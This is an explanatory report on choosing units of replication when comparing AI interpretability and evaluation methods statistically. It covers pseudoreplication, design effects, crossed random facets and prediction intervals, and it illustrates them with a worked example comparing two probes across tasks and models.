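# Choosing units of replication when comparing interpretability and evaluation methods statistically

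## What counts as a replicate when two methods are compared

Interpretability methods work out what happens inside a trained AI model, and evaluation methods score what the model does. To find out which of two methods is better at the same job, a researcher runs both under the same conditions and compares their scores. The difference in scores would vary somewhat under other conditions, so it needs an error bar. The correct width of that bar depends on the unit of replication, which is the thing whose independent repetition supports the conclusion, and a study with thousands of scores may contain only a handful of these units.

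The methods being compared vary. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off a model's internal activations, such as whether the model is processing a false statement, and researchers compare two probes by their accuracy. A circuit-finding algorithm searches for the small part of a model that carries out a particular behaviour. Auditing tools help an investigator uncover hidden behaviour, so the natural score is the share of cases in which the investigator succeeds. Researchers can also compare ways of scoring a benchmark, such as an exact-match rule and a second model that grades the answers.

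Almost any such score depends on five kinds of condition. The task is the job the researcher tries the method on. The model is the system whose internals or answers the method examines. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which sets the starting weights and training order of anything the method trains. The prompt is the instruction wrapped around each question, and the input is the individual question or text. Measurement theorists call each kind of condition a facet and each of its values a level. Some methods add other facets. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a circuit's score also depends on how the researcher ablates, or switches off, parts of the model.

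### Scores, errors and the layout of a study

Suppose a researcher compares probes A and B on four tasks with 100 inputs each. Each recorded score is an observation, so each probe has 400 observations. A's accuracy exceeds B's by 2, 6, −1 and 5 percentage points on the four tasks, a mean of 3. The variance measures how widely these differences scatter. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean (1 + 9 + 16 + 4) divided by one less than the number of differences, which gives 10. The unit of replication in this calculation is the task, so there are four independent values. Dividing the variance by that number and taking the square root gives the standard error, √(10/4), or about 1.6 points. It estimates how far the mean from four tasks typically falls from the mean over an unlimited supply of tasks.

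Two facets are crossed if every level of one is combined with every level of the other. Probe and task are crossed here, since both probes run on all four tasks. Inputs are nested in tasks because each input belongs to only one task. Nesting can go several layers deep. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of chicks nested within a clutch and clutches within a mother.

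Crossing facets quickly produces many observations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 ways of running and scoring a circuit search by combining seven search objectives, seven ways of ablating, two prompt variants, five seeds and several other settings. All of them use one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name, so a claim about models or tasks has only one unit of replication. The paper accounts for this by limiting its error bars to the grid of settings it examined.

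Running both methods on the same inputs has a large advantage because subtracting the two scores on an input removes whatever made that input hard for both (Williams, 2026, *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*). The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so it shrinks as the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that, across 40 comparisons between language models, the usual unpaired formula required about twice as many questions as a paired one (a median factor of 2.15). Pairing does not remove the variation from a method-by-task interaction, in which A beats B on some tasks and loses on others, so the differences within a task still resemble one another.

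### Trained systems and the procedures that produce them

"Probe A" can mean either one trained classifier that a company plans to attach to one model as a monitor, or a recipe that other people will run on their own models with their own data. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, distinguish the trained system from the procedure that produces it, which they call the "method". The system and the method need different error bars.

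When a researcher compares two finished systems, the seeds and training data are fixed, but how each system would do on other inputs of the same kind is still uncertain. The researcher can estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the old one, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. When the comparison is between two training procedures, the seed matters too, because another run would produce a different system and one seed may happen to give a good starting point. Ferrer and colleagues point out that using the same seed for both procedures does not help, because it can be lucky for one and unlucky for the other. They advise training several systems per procedure with different seeds and pooling the bootstrap results.

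Training data raise the same problem, but varying them takes more compute because each new training set requires training again. A researcher who cannot do this may keep one training set, but then has to claim only that the gain is X% when both procedures train on that set, which is a narrower claim than a gain of X% in the field at large.

Williams, following a taxonomy that Thomas Dietterich published in 1998, adds a further step, which is to compare learning procedures across many tasks and treat the tasks themselves as a sample. Much interpretability research makes claims this broad. A circuit is also the output of a procedure, so one circuit from one run is weak evidence about the algorithm that found it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends that researchers report how much a circuit changes when they resample the inputs.

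### Pseudoreplication

The ecologist Hurlbert, in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), gave the name pseudoreplication to the old mistake of counting observations as if they were units. He imagined a researcher testing whether maple leaves rot at different rates in 1 metre and in 10 metres of lake water. The researcher sinks eight bags of leaves together at one spot at the shallow depth and eight more at one spot at the deeper one, and a month later finds a significant difference. The test is legitimate, but it can show only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

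Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for treating such a result as evidence of a difference between depths. He defined it as testing for an effect with an error term that does not suit the hypothesis. He checked 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Under his definition, the problem is the combination of a design with a claim, so the same sixteen bags are still good evidence about the two spots.

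Another of his leaf experiments is closer to a comparison of methods. A researcher places eight bags of oak leaves and eight of maple at random in one small plot, and can then validly test whether the two species decay at different rates in that plot. Conclusions about the whole 1-metre depth line require several plots along it, and conclusions about a class of lakes require several lakes. Two probes that share the inputs of one task are like the oak and maple leaves in one plot.

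Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, distinguishes an experimental unit, the smallest entity that a researcher can randomly assign to a different treatment, from an observation, which is any recorded value. In his example, two rats from a population with a true mean of 50 on some measure are each measured ten times. Treating the 20 values as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean, and a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging each rat's values first leaves two data points, which give an interval from −46.3 to 119.4 and a p-value of 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would narrow the incorrect interval further but barely change the width of the correct one.

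Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, added the biological unit, the entity that the conclusion is about. Testing whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice requires several strains of each, however many mice there are per strain, because the claim is about strains. In 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, Lazic et al. found correct replication in 22% and pseudoreplication in 46%. The rest gave too little information to tell.

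This addition matters for comparing methods because the assignment rule alone would be misleading. A researcher can run either probe on any single input, so each input could be a unit under that rule. That is right for a claim about a single task, but the unit is the task for a claim about tasks in general, and the model for a claim about models. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies the same reasoning to language models, treating 40 prompts put to one model in one session as 40 observations clustered in that session, much as one person who reads 40 sentences is still one participant.

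Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, grant that the idea of pseudoreplication at first drew attention to important concerns, but object that it became a doctrine for accepting or rejecting papers with very little critical analysis behind it. In a rebuttal twenty years after his original article, Hurlbert himself pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments permit a valid test. A study of one task still cannot support a claim about tasks in general, but these points suggest measuring how similar the observations within a unit are.

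### The design effect

Inputs from the same task are seldom identical, so 250 of them carry more information than one, but less than 250 independent inputs would. The design effect measures this loss of information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples and defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The design effect depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In a comparison of two methods, the relevant ρ is that of the paired differences, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), where the clusters are tasks.

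Write B for the variance of the differences between tasks and W for their variance within a task, so that ρ = B/(B + W). With k tasks and m inputs in each, the variance of the mean difference is

B/k + W/(km) = [(B + W)/(km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first bracket on the right is the variance that km independent observations would have. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, and dividing km by it gives the effective number of observations.

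Suppose two methods are compared on 8 tasks with 250 inputs each, giving 2,000 paired observations, and 5% of the variance lies between tasks (ρ = 0.05). Even this small share gives a design effect of 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, so the 2,000 observations are equivalent to about 2,000 / 13.45 ≈ 149 independent ones. A researcher who treats all 2,000 as independent reports a standard error about 3.7 times too small. The table keeps ρ at 0.05 and varies the layout of tasks and inputs.

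| Tasks | Inputs per task | Observations | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 2.20 | 91 |
| 8 | 250 | 2,000 | 13.45 | 149 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 125.95 | 159 |
| 16 | 125 | 2,000 | 7.20 | 278 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |

Increasing the inputs per task from 250 to 2,500 adds ten effective observations and cuts the standard error by about 3%. Spreading the original 2,000 inputs over twice as many tasks nearly doubles the effective number of observations. More inputs per task shrink the second term of the formula toward zero but leave B/k unchanged, because m divides W but not B. With 8 tasks, the effective number cannot exceed k/ρ = 8/0.05 = 160.

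The same ceiling applies to medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of clusters in each arm must exceed ρ times the number of people the arm would need if everyone were independent. In its example, a trial with 20 midwifery teams per arm aims to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would take 385 independent women per arm for 80% power. At ρ = 0.07 the product is about 27, so 20 teams per arm are too few, however many women each team recruits. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for a single cluster of human ratings, which can never carry more information than 1/ρ independent ratings.

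Measured values of ρ range widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a benchmark that draws about 45 questions from each industrial maintenance rule. For individual models' scores, ρ averages 0.896, so the whole benchmark provides as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repeated ratings of one item by one model can be nearly as redundant. On one test set in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

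Paired differences can be far less correlated within clusters, but large clusters magnify the effect of even a small ρ. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by their 14 subjects and compared neighbouring models on its leaderboard. The median ρ was 0.001, but one pair had a ρ of 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, that gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap between the two models from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

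Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the spread of scores by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 mathematics problems. A model's score had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. On held-out templates, the spread grew by a factor of 3.5, while the simple formula predicted 2.8. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but 100 templates made up much of the real pool. A version that accounted for the finite pool came within 1% of the measured factor.

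The effective number of 149 describes the variance of the mean and assumes that the researcher knows ρ, but in practice ρ has to be estimated from the same eight tasks. The simplest sound analysis averages the 250 differences within each task and treats the eight averages as the data. With seven degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96. With too few clusters, the variation between them cannot be estimated from the data at all. Qiu also drew sets of 40 software-repair problems from a few code repositories and built intervals by resampling whole repositories. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

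These calculations apply when the eight tasks represent other tasks too. A facet is random if its observed levels represent a wider set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if the conclusion is only about the observed levels. If the question is only which probe does better on these eight tasks, then task is fixed, the term B/k drops out, and each of the 2,000 inputs counts as a full replicate. Harrison and colleagues doubt that any absolute rule can classify facets as random or fixed, because the classification depends on the goal of the analysis.

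## Separating a method's average effect from its variation across tasks and models

Comparisons of interpretability methods usually vary at least two things at once, such as the task and the model. A researcher who tries two probes on eight tasks in three models wants the result to hold for other tasks and models, so both tasks and models are units of replication. The design effect handles one kind of cluster at a time. With two kinds, it helps to break a single paired difference into its components.

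### The paired difference

Suppose a researcher runs methods A and B on the same input from one task, in one model. Some influences change both scores by the same amount. For example, the task may be hard, the model's activations may be difficult to read, the model may be bad at this particular task, or the input may be ambiguous. Other influences favour one method. A may suit tasks about short factual statements better than B does, or work best in large models. Statisticians call the overall influence of a facet, such as the task or model, on the scores its main effect, and its influence on the gap between the methods an interaction with method.

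Subtracting B's score from A's removes everything the two scores share and leaves

D = δ + a(task) + b(model) + c(task, model) + e.

Here δ is A's advantage averaged over all the tasks and models that the conclusion is about. a(task) is how far A's advantage on a task, averaged over models, is above or below δ, and b(model) is the same difference for a model, averaged over tasks. c(task, model) is the remaining difference specific to one combination of task and model, and e is what remains for the individual input, including any randomness in the answers. The terms a, b, c and e each average zero, and their standard deviations are σa, σb, σc and σe.

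Psychologists have long analyzed experiments with this structure, where participants and the words or faces they respond to take the place of tasks and models. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that when every participant responds to every face under both conditions, differences in participants' average responses do not affect the standard error of the condition effect, but differences in how strongly they react to the change of condition increase it.

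The main effects cancel only if both methods face the same conditions with the same weights. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* about leaderboards for AI agents, where a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. Many combinations of model and scaffold are missing from these leaderboards. If two models ran under different scaffolds, the difference between their scores includes the difference between the scaffolds. The same problem arises when a researcher tests probe A on eight tasks and takes probe B's average from a paper that used five of them.

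Pairing also shrinks e, and averaging over repeated answers to each input shrinks it further, but neither changes a, b or c. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging cuts the standard error of the paired difference from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2 for typical pairs of models. For two competitors, the paired t-test is equivalent to a repeated-measures analysis of variance on the original scores, whose F-statistic is the square of the paired t-statistic (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

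The variance of a(task) differs from the method-by-task variance that an analysis of the original scores would report, because a(task) is the difference between two interaction terms, A's for that task minus B's. If the two terms have the same variance and correlation r, the variance of a(task) is 2(1 − r) times that variance, or twice it when the terms are independent. Two versions of the same probe probably suit the same tasks, so they will have a smaller σa than two unrelated methods.

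Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so one condition's interaction term is the negative of the other's. The variance of the difference between conditions is then four times the interaction variance, compared with twice for independent terms. If the difference between methods has a standard deviation across tasks (σa) of 6 points, the method-by-task standard deviation is 4.2 points with independent terms and 3 points under the ±1 coding. Researchers who borrow a variance from another study to plan a new one should check which convention it follows.

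### The variance of the average, and a running example

Let a study cross T tasks with M models and run I inputs in each combination, or cell. The natural estimate of δ is the mean of all TMI differences. Each task's value of a(task) enters MI of those differences, so it carries a weight of MI/(TMI) = 1/T in the mean. The tasks together contribute the average of T independent values, which has variance σ²a/T. By the same reasoning the models contribute an average of M values, the cells an average of TM values and the inputs an average of TMI. The terms are independent of one another, so their variances add:

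Var(mean difference) = σ²a/T + σ²b/M + σ²c/(TM) + σ²e/(TMI).

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a researcher compares two probes, A and B, on 8 tasks in 3 models, with 200 inputs for each combination of task and model. A's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher on average. The table gives the standard deviations, in percentage points, and how much each term adds to the variance of the mean.

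| Term | Standard deviation | Variance | Independent values | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, a | 6 | 36 | 8 | 4.50 |
| Model, b | 4 | 16 | 3 | 5.33 |
| Task–model combination, c | 5 | 25 | 24 | 1.04 |
| Input, e | 40 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 0.33 |

A standard deviation of 40 points across inputs is ordinary when each answer is either right or wrong. The difference between the two probes on a single input can then only be −100, 0 or +100 points, and a standard deviation of 40 means that they disagree on about 17% of inputs.

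The contributions add up to 11.2, and the square root gives a standard error of 3.35 points. A researcher who treats the 4,800 differences as independent would divide their overall standard deviation, about 41, by √4,800 and get 0.59. That would put A's lead of 5 points more than eight standard errors from zero. With the correct standard error, the lead is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence that A is better on average. For estimating δ, the 4,800 differences are equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

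Input-level noise makes up 95% of the variance of a single difference but only 3% of the variance of the mean, because the study averages it over 4,800 values. Variation across models contributes the most to the variance of the mean, even though σb is smaller than σa, because the study has only three models.

Averaging within tasks is sound when task is the only random facet, but not when model is a random facet too. The eight task averages would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, which gives a standard error of 2.42. All eight come from the same three models, so if A happens to do unusually well on those models, every task average rises together and the spread between tasks doesn't reflect it. The standard error of 2.42 is therefore appropriate only for a claim about these three models. Averaging within models instead gives a standard error of 2.59, which is appropriate only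 for a claim about these eight tasks. Judd and colleagues describe the equivalent practice in memory research, where a researcher computes each participant's mean over the whole word list and then runs an ordinary t-test. They warn that this seriously inflates the rate of false positives when the conclusion is also about other words.

The last term of the formula assumes that e is independent across models. If all three models receive the same 200 inputs for a task, an input that suits A in one model may suit A in the others too, in which case the three cells share part of e. If they shared all of it, the last contribution would rise from 0.33 to 1 and the standard error from 3.35 to 3.45. This hardly matters here, but it would in a study with few inputs and many models.

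### Average advantage, variation and the next case

A standard error measures how precisely the study estimates δ. Medical statisticians who combine results from several trials distinguish estimating an average effect from two other aims. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a study of how well methods for combining trials perform, lists all three: the average effect of a treatment, how much the effect varies between trials, and the effect in a future setting, including the probability that the treatment will work there. For the two probes, the corresponding questions are whether A is better on average, how much its advantage varies from case to case, and whether it will do better on an untested task and model.

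Method A can be better on average and still lose to B in many task–model pairs. Suppose A's true average advantage, δ, is exactly 5 points. The effect in a new task–model pair is then 5 + a + b + c, with a standard deviation of √(36 + 16 + 25), or 8.8 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, A wins in about 72% of pairs and B in the other 28%. More data would not change these shares, because they reflect variation in the effect across pairs and the calculation already treats δ as known.

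A's win rate also depends on whether a new case is a new task or a new model. If results were averaged over many models, A would win on about 80% of tasks, since only the task term a would still vary. If they were averaged over many tasks, A would win in about 89% of models.

In practice δ is uncertain, so the 72% is too. The average could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 11.6 points (about two standard errors either side of the estimate), which would put A's share of wins between 43% and 91%.

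Real variation between tasks can be much larger than in the example. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on the same question-answering data in several languages. They scored the overlap between each answer and the reference from 0 to 100. The gap between two of the models, Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, was 20 points in Hindi and 6 points in the opposite direction in German. The standard errors within each language were only 0.9 and 1.4 points, so sampling noise cannot explain the reversal. For each model, the standard deviation of scores between languages was at least four times the typical figure within a language. Sälevä and colleagues conclude that error bars for a multilingual average should come from resampling the languages as well as the test questions.

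*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, provides a comparable case in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. The researchers compared probes trained on these features with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. The sparse-autoencoder probes did worse on average but better on some datasets.

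To test whether those wins were useful, they had a procedure choose the best probe for each dataset by its validation score. It chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on the held-out test data was slightly lower than when it chose among ordinary probes only. At least some of the apparent wins must therefore have been luck. A count of the datasets on which a method wins mixes true variation in the effect with sampling noise. The two probes in the running example would show the same mixture to a lesser degree, because sampling 200 inputs per cell adds a variance of 8 to the true variance of 77.

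### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the average effect, δ. In the example it runs from about −1.6 to 11.6 if the variances are known. It would be wider in an actual study, which would have to estimate the variation between models from only three models. A prediction interval gives a range for the effect in a new case, so it includes both the variation between cases and the uncertainty in δ. Adding the two variances gives 77 + 11.2 = 88.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.4 points and a 95% prediction interval from about −13 to 23. Adding tasks and models to a study narrows the confidence interval toward a single value, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than about 17 points on each side of δ.

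Both intervals are well established in random-effects meta-analysis, the branch of medical statistics that assumes a treatment's true effect differs from trial to trial. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argued that reporting only the average leaves out the most important results. They compared eight real trials of human albumin, which showed no detectable variation in the effect, with 80 invented studies, some with positive effects and some with negative ones. They designed the invented set to have exactly the same estimated average and standard error as the eight trials, so a reader who saw only those two numbers could not tell which set had the consistent effects.

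They proposed a prediction interval, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* writes out as

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the estimated average, τ̂² the estimated variance of the true effects, SE the standard error of μ̂, and t a critical value from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k studies. The choice of k − 2 is an ad hoc allowance for the error in τ̂². The formula covers one random facet, with studies in the role of tasks. For two crossed facets, the sum σ²a + σ²b + σ²c takes the place of τ̂².

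Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. The average deficit was clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction interval for a new study was wider, from −0.01 to 0.74. A Bayesian version, which accounted more fully for uncertainty in the variation, gave a 95% probability of a deficit in a new study. The variation between studies is modest here, so considering it barely changes the practical conclusion, whereas it changes the conclusion a great deal in the example of the two probes.

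Prediction intervals are hard to estimate from few units. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies and recorded the share of true effects each interval covered. A nominal 95% interval is meant to cover 95% of them only on average over many repetitions. With few studies, many intervals covered almost all the true effects while others covered far less than 95%, so no single published interval can be assumed to contain 95% of future effects. Intervals from the formula of Higgins and colleagues covered less than 95% even on average when there were few studies. A comparison of probes on three models has the same problem, so its prediction interval is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

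Some readers will find a proportion easier to use than an interval. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the expected share of comparable studies in which a treatment brings a clinically relevant benefit or harm. If a gap of less than 2 points between the two probes doesn't matter in practice, and δ is 5, then A is usefully better in about 63% of task–model pairs and usefully worse in 21%. These figures are more informative than the 72% of pairs in which A leads at all, because that share includes leads as small as a tenth of a point.

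An average can hide differences between groups, as in a comparison of two medical tests. *Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication* (Witowski, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI test with Oncotype DX, a standard genetic test, in three groups of patients. It scored each test by the share of patient pairs that the test ranked correctly by risk. A random-effects model gave pooled scores of 0.67 for the AI test and 0.61 for Oncotype DX. The AI test led by 0.08 and 0.15 in two groups but trailed by 0.04 in the third, the largest. The confidence intervals within each group are wide enough that this reversal may be due to chance, but three groups are too few to establish whether the AI test would do better at a fourth hospital.

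### Whether to average over unlike tasks

Reporting an average is most justified when one choice has to serve many purposes. A company that will install a single probe across all its systems gains δ per system on average by picking A, even though B would have been better in 28% of cases. Higgins and colleagues likewise acknowledge that health care providers may care most about a treatment's average efficacy. But a researcher who can try both probes on a single task needs the effect on that task, and δ is only an initial estimate of it.

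Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, accepts that averages help people find good models, but denies that they justify calling one model superior. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and flagged a pair if the average gap was at most 0.2 standard deviations of the per-task differences, if the leader won on at most 60% of tasks, or if removing 20% of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order. The flagged share ranged from 39% of pairs on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, to 75% on a leaderboard for time-series forecasting. The shares are high partly because one failed check was enough and because the top models on a leaderboard tend to score close together. Even so, on the forecasting leaderboard, the model with the better average won on only 54% of datasets in a typical pair.

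Oh also found that the flagged share on MMLU stayed about the same whether the analysis used 7 subjects or all 57, and took this as a sign that adding tasks does not solve the problem. The paired-difference equation suggests a narrower interpretation. Two of the checks, the standardized gap and the share of wins, measure δ relative to the spread between tasks. That ratio does not depend on the number of tasks, though more tasks would still make the estimate of δ more precise. The checks can also miss uncertainty from another facet. Probe A would probably pass both, with a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations and wins on roughly six of the eight tasks, although the study cannot rule out that B is better on average in other models.

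A deeper objection is that δ depends on the mix of tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) treats the plain average over tasks, which weights them equally, and a weighted average as different quantities to estimate. Suppose that six of the eight tasks in the example involve short factual statements, on which A leads by 8 points on average, and two involve long dialogues, on which A trails by 4. The overall mean is still (6 × 8 − 2 × 4)/8 = 5. For a user whose work is 80% dialogue, the weighted average is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.6, so B is the better choice even if the benchmark mean is correct. A is ahead only for users whose work is more than one third factual statements.

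The usual reply is to report the effect for each type of task, so that readers can apply their own weights. Splitting tasks by type also explains some of the variation. If three quarters of all tasks are factual, the difference between the types accounts for 27 of the 36 units of task variance, and σa within a type falls from 6 points to 3. A's share of wins is then about 87% for factual statements and 29% for dialogues, which is more useful to know than the overall 72%.

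Splitting the tasks makes the estimates less precise. The estimate for dialogues uses only two tasks and has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the study cannot establish that A is worse there. The 12-point gap between the two types is clearer, with a standard error of 3.7, because both types use the same three models and b cancels from the comparison. That calculation assumes that the researcher chose the types before seeing the results. With eight tasks, someone who tries enough groupings afterwards will find one that appears to explain the variation. Mátrai and colleagues recommend subgroups as one way to deal with large variation, but observe that they often leave much of it unexplained. In that case, the average needs a prediction interval and a list of the tasks it includes, with their weights.

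## Which facets to treat as random

The standard error for probes A and B is 3.35 points when both tasks and models are treated as random facets. Treating tasks, models, or both as fixed gives three other standard errors from the same 4,800 differences.

| Tasks | Models | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead | Conditions the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3.35 | −1.6 to 11.6 | Other tasks and models of the same kinds |
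| Random | Fixed | 2.42 | 0.2 to 9.8 | Other tasks, in these three models |
| Fixed | Random | 2.59 | −0.1 to 10.1 | These eight tasks, in other models |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0.58 | 3.9 to 6.1 | These eight tasks in these three models |

The intervals are again calculated as if the variances were known. Fixing a facet removes its term from the variance of the mean, but the combination term c drops out only when both facets are fixed, because otherwise new combinations could still occur.

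A's estimated lead is 5 points in every row, but the interval excludes zero in only two rows. A researcher who chose the row after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the lead is statistically significant, so the choice needs a reason that does not depend on the data.

### The argument and its origin

A researcher claims a result for some set of conditions, which measurement theorists call the universe of generalization. The claim "probe A detects false statements better than probe B" covers tasks and models that the researcher never tried. The study's eight tasks and three models are only part of that universe, and someone else testing the same claim could reasonably have picked others. Because A's advantage varies across tasks and models, the average depends partly on which ones the study included, and the claim's error bar has to reflect that.

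Few researchers could avoid the argument by saying that they don't generalize. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compared psychology with machine learning and found that papers in both fields imply that their claims hold beyond the dataset and implementation studied, often without specifying the population. Whether A's advantage really differs between tasks is an empirical question. If it does not, σa is zero and treating tasks as random adds nothing to the true standard error.

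In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni proposes treating a facet as random if its levels could change in a replication without altering the research question, and as fixed if changing it would make the replication a study of something else. He illustrates the problem with treating a random facet as fixed using the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of a word more slowly when the word spells out a different colour. He simulated 20 experiments that shared one true effect, each with 20 new participants and 200 trials per participant. When the analysis ignored differences between participants, the interval from any one experiment was so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside it.

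Psychologists rarely make that mistake with participants, but for decades they made it with words. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, although R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits Coleman with raising the problem in 1964. Suppose an experimenter compares how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Some selections of words will make nouns look faster to read, and others verbs, even if the two classes do not differ on average. Testing more people on the same 40 words gives a more precise answer only about those words.

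Clark's remedy combines two analyses. F₁ is the F-statistic from an analysis of participants' averages, F₂ is the one from an analysis of words' averages, and the combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂).

In a comparison of two conditions, F is the squared ratio of the effect to its standard error, so the formula amounts to adding the squared standard errors of the two analyses. For the two probes, with tasks and models in place of participants and words, this gives √(2.42² + 2.59²), or about 3.5 points. This is slightly above the correct 3.35 because c and e count twice, once in each analysis. The double counting matters more when there is little other variation. In their simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ was very conservative when items varied little or when participants responded similarly to the treatment. Using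 F₁ or F₂ alone was worse in extreme cases, producing at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

Psycholinguists commonly ran the two analyses separately. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* calls this better than analysing participants alone, but notes that it still doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate. In the probe comparison, for example, a 5.2-point lead for A would be 2.1 standard errors from zero in the analysis by task and 2.0 in the analysis by model, passing both tests at the usual threshold of 1.96. With both facets random, the same lead would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

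Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In one kind of study they discuss, participants see photographs of particular Black and White people before a test of implicit attitudes. The photographs are meant to represent whole categories, yet analyses seldom account for the choice of photographs. Drawing on this paper and later work, Yarkoni reports that false-positive rates could easily exceed 60% in many studies under realistic assumptions. In theory, the rate approaches 100% when there are very many participants, very few stimuli and large differences between stimuli.

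### Objections

Wike and Church objected in 1976 that experimenters deliberately choose the words in their experiments rather than sampling them. This matters because standard errors depend on random sampling, a dependence that Berk and Freedman call "a matter of mathematical necessity" (quoted in Koplenig's 2019 *Against statistical significance*). Interpretability researchers don't sample tasks either. They use a dataset because it is available, an earlier paper used it, or the method looks likely to work on it.

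Treating tasks as fixed solves this only if the researcher also narrows the claim. As Yarkoni points out, omitting a facet from a statistical model amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero. Treating tasks as random means assuming that untested tasks resemble the tested ones about as much as the tested ones resemble one another. A researcher who treats tasks as fixed but still writes about tasks in general needs the much less plausible assumption that A's average advantage is the same on any set of tasks. The objection is right about bias, though. If the researcher kept the eight tasks on which A had done well in a pilot, A's average advantage over the universe of tasks may be far below 5 points, and none of the four standard errors would reflect that bias.

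Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, raised a different difficulty about experimental design. Experimenters often match words across conditions, or counterbalance them so that every word appears in both conditions across participants. Schuurman (2011) summarises the resulting advice as follows. Careful matching or counterbalancing greatly reduces the bias in the analysis by participants (F₁), so that analysis is enough, and min F′ is for studies where neither is possible.

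Running both probes on the same inputs is complete counterbalancing, which removes the differences in difficulty that Raaijmakers et al. had in mind but leaves a(task). Their advice is therefore sound for claims about the tested items, or where the effect hardly varies between items. A claim about other tasks needs evidence that σa is small, which the design alone can't provide.

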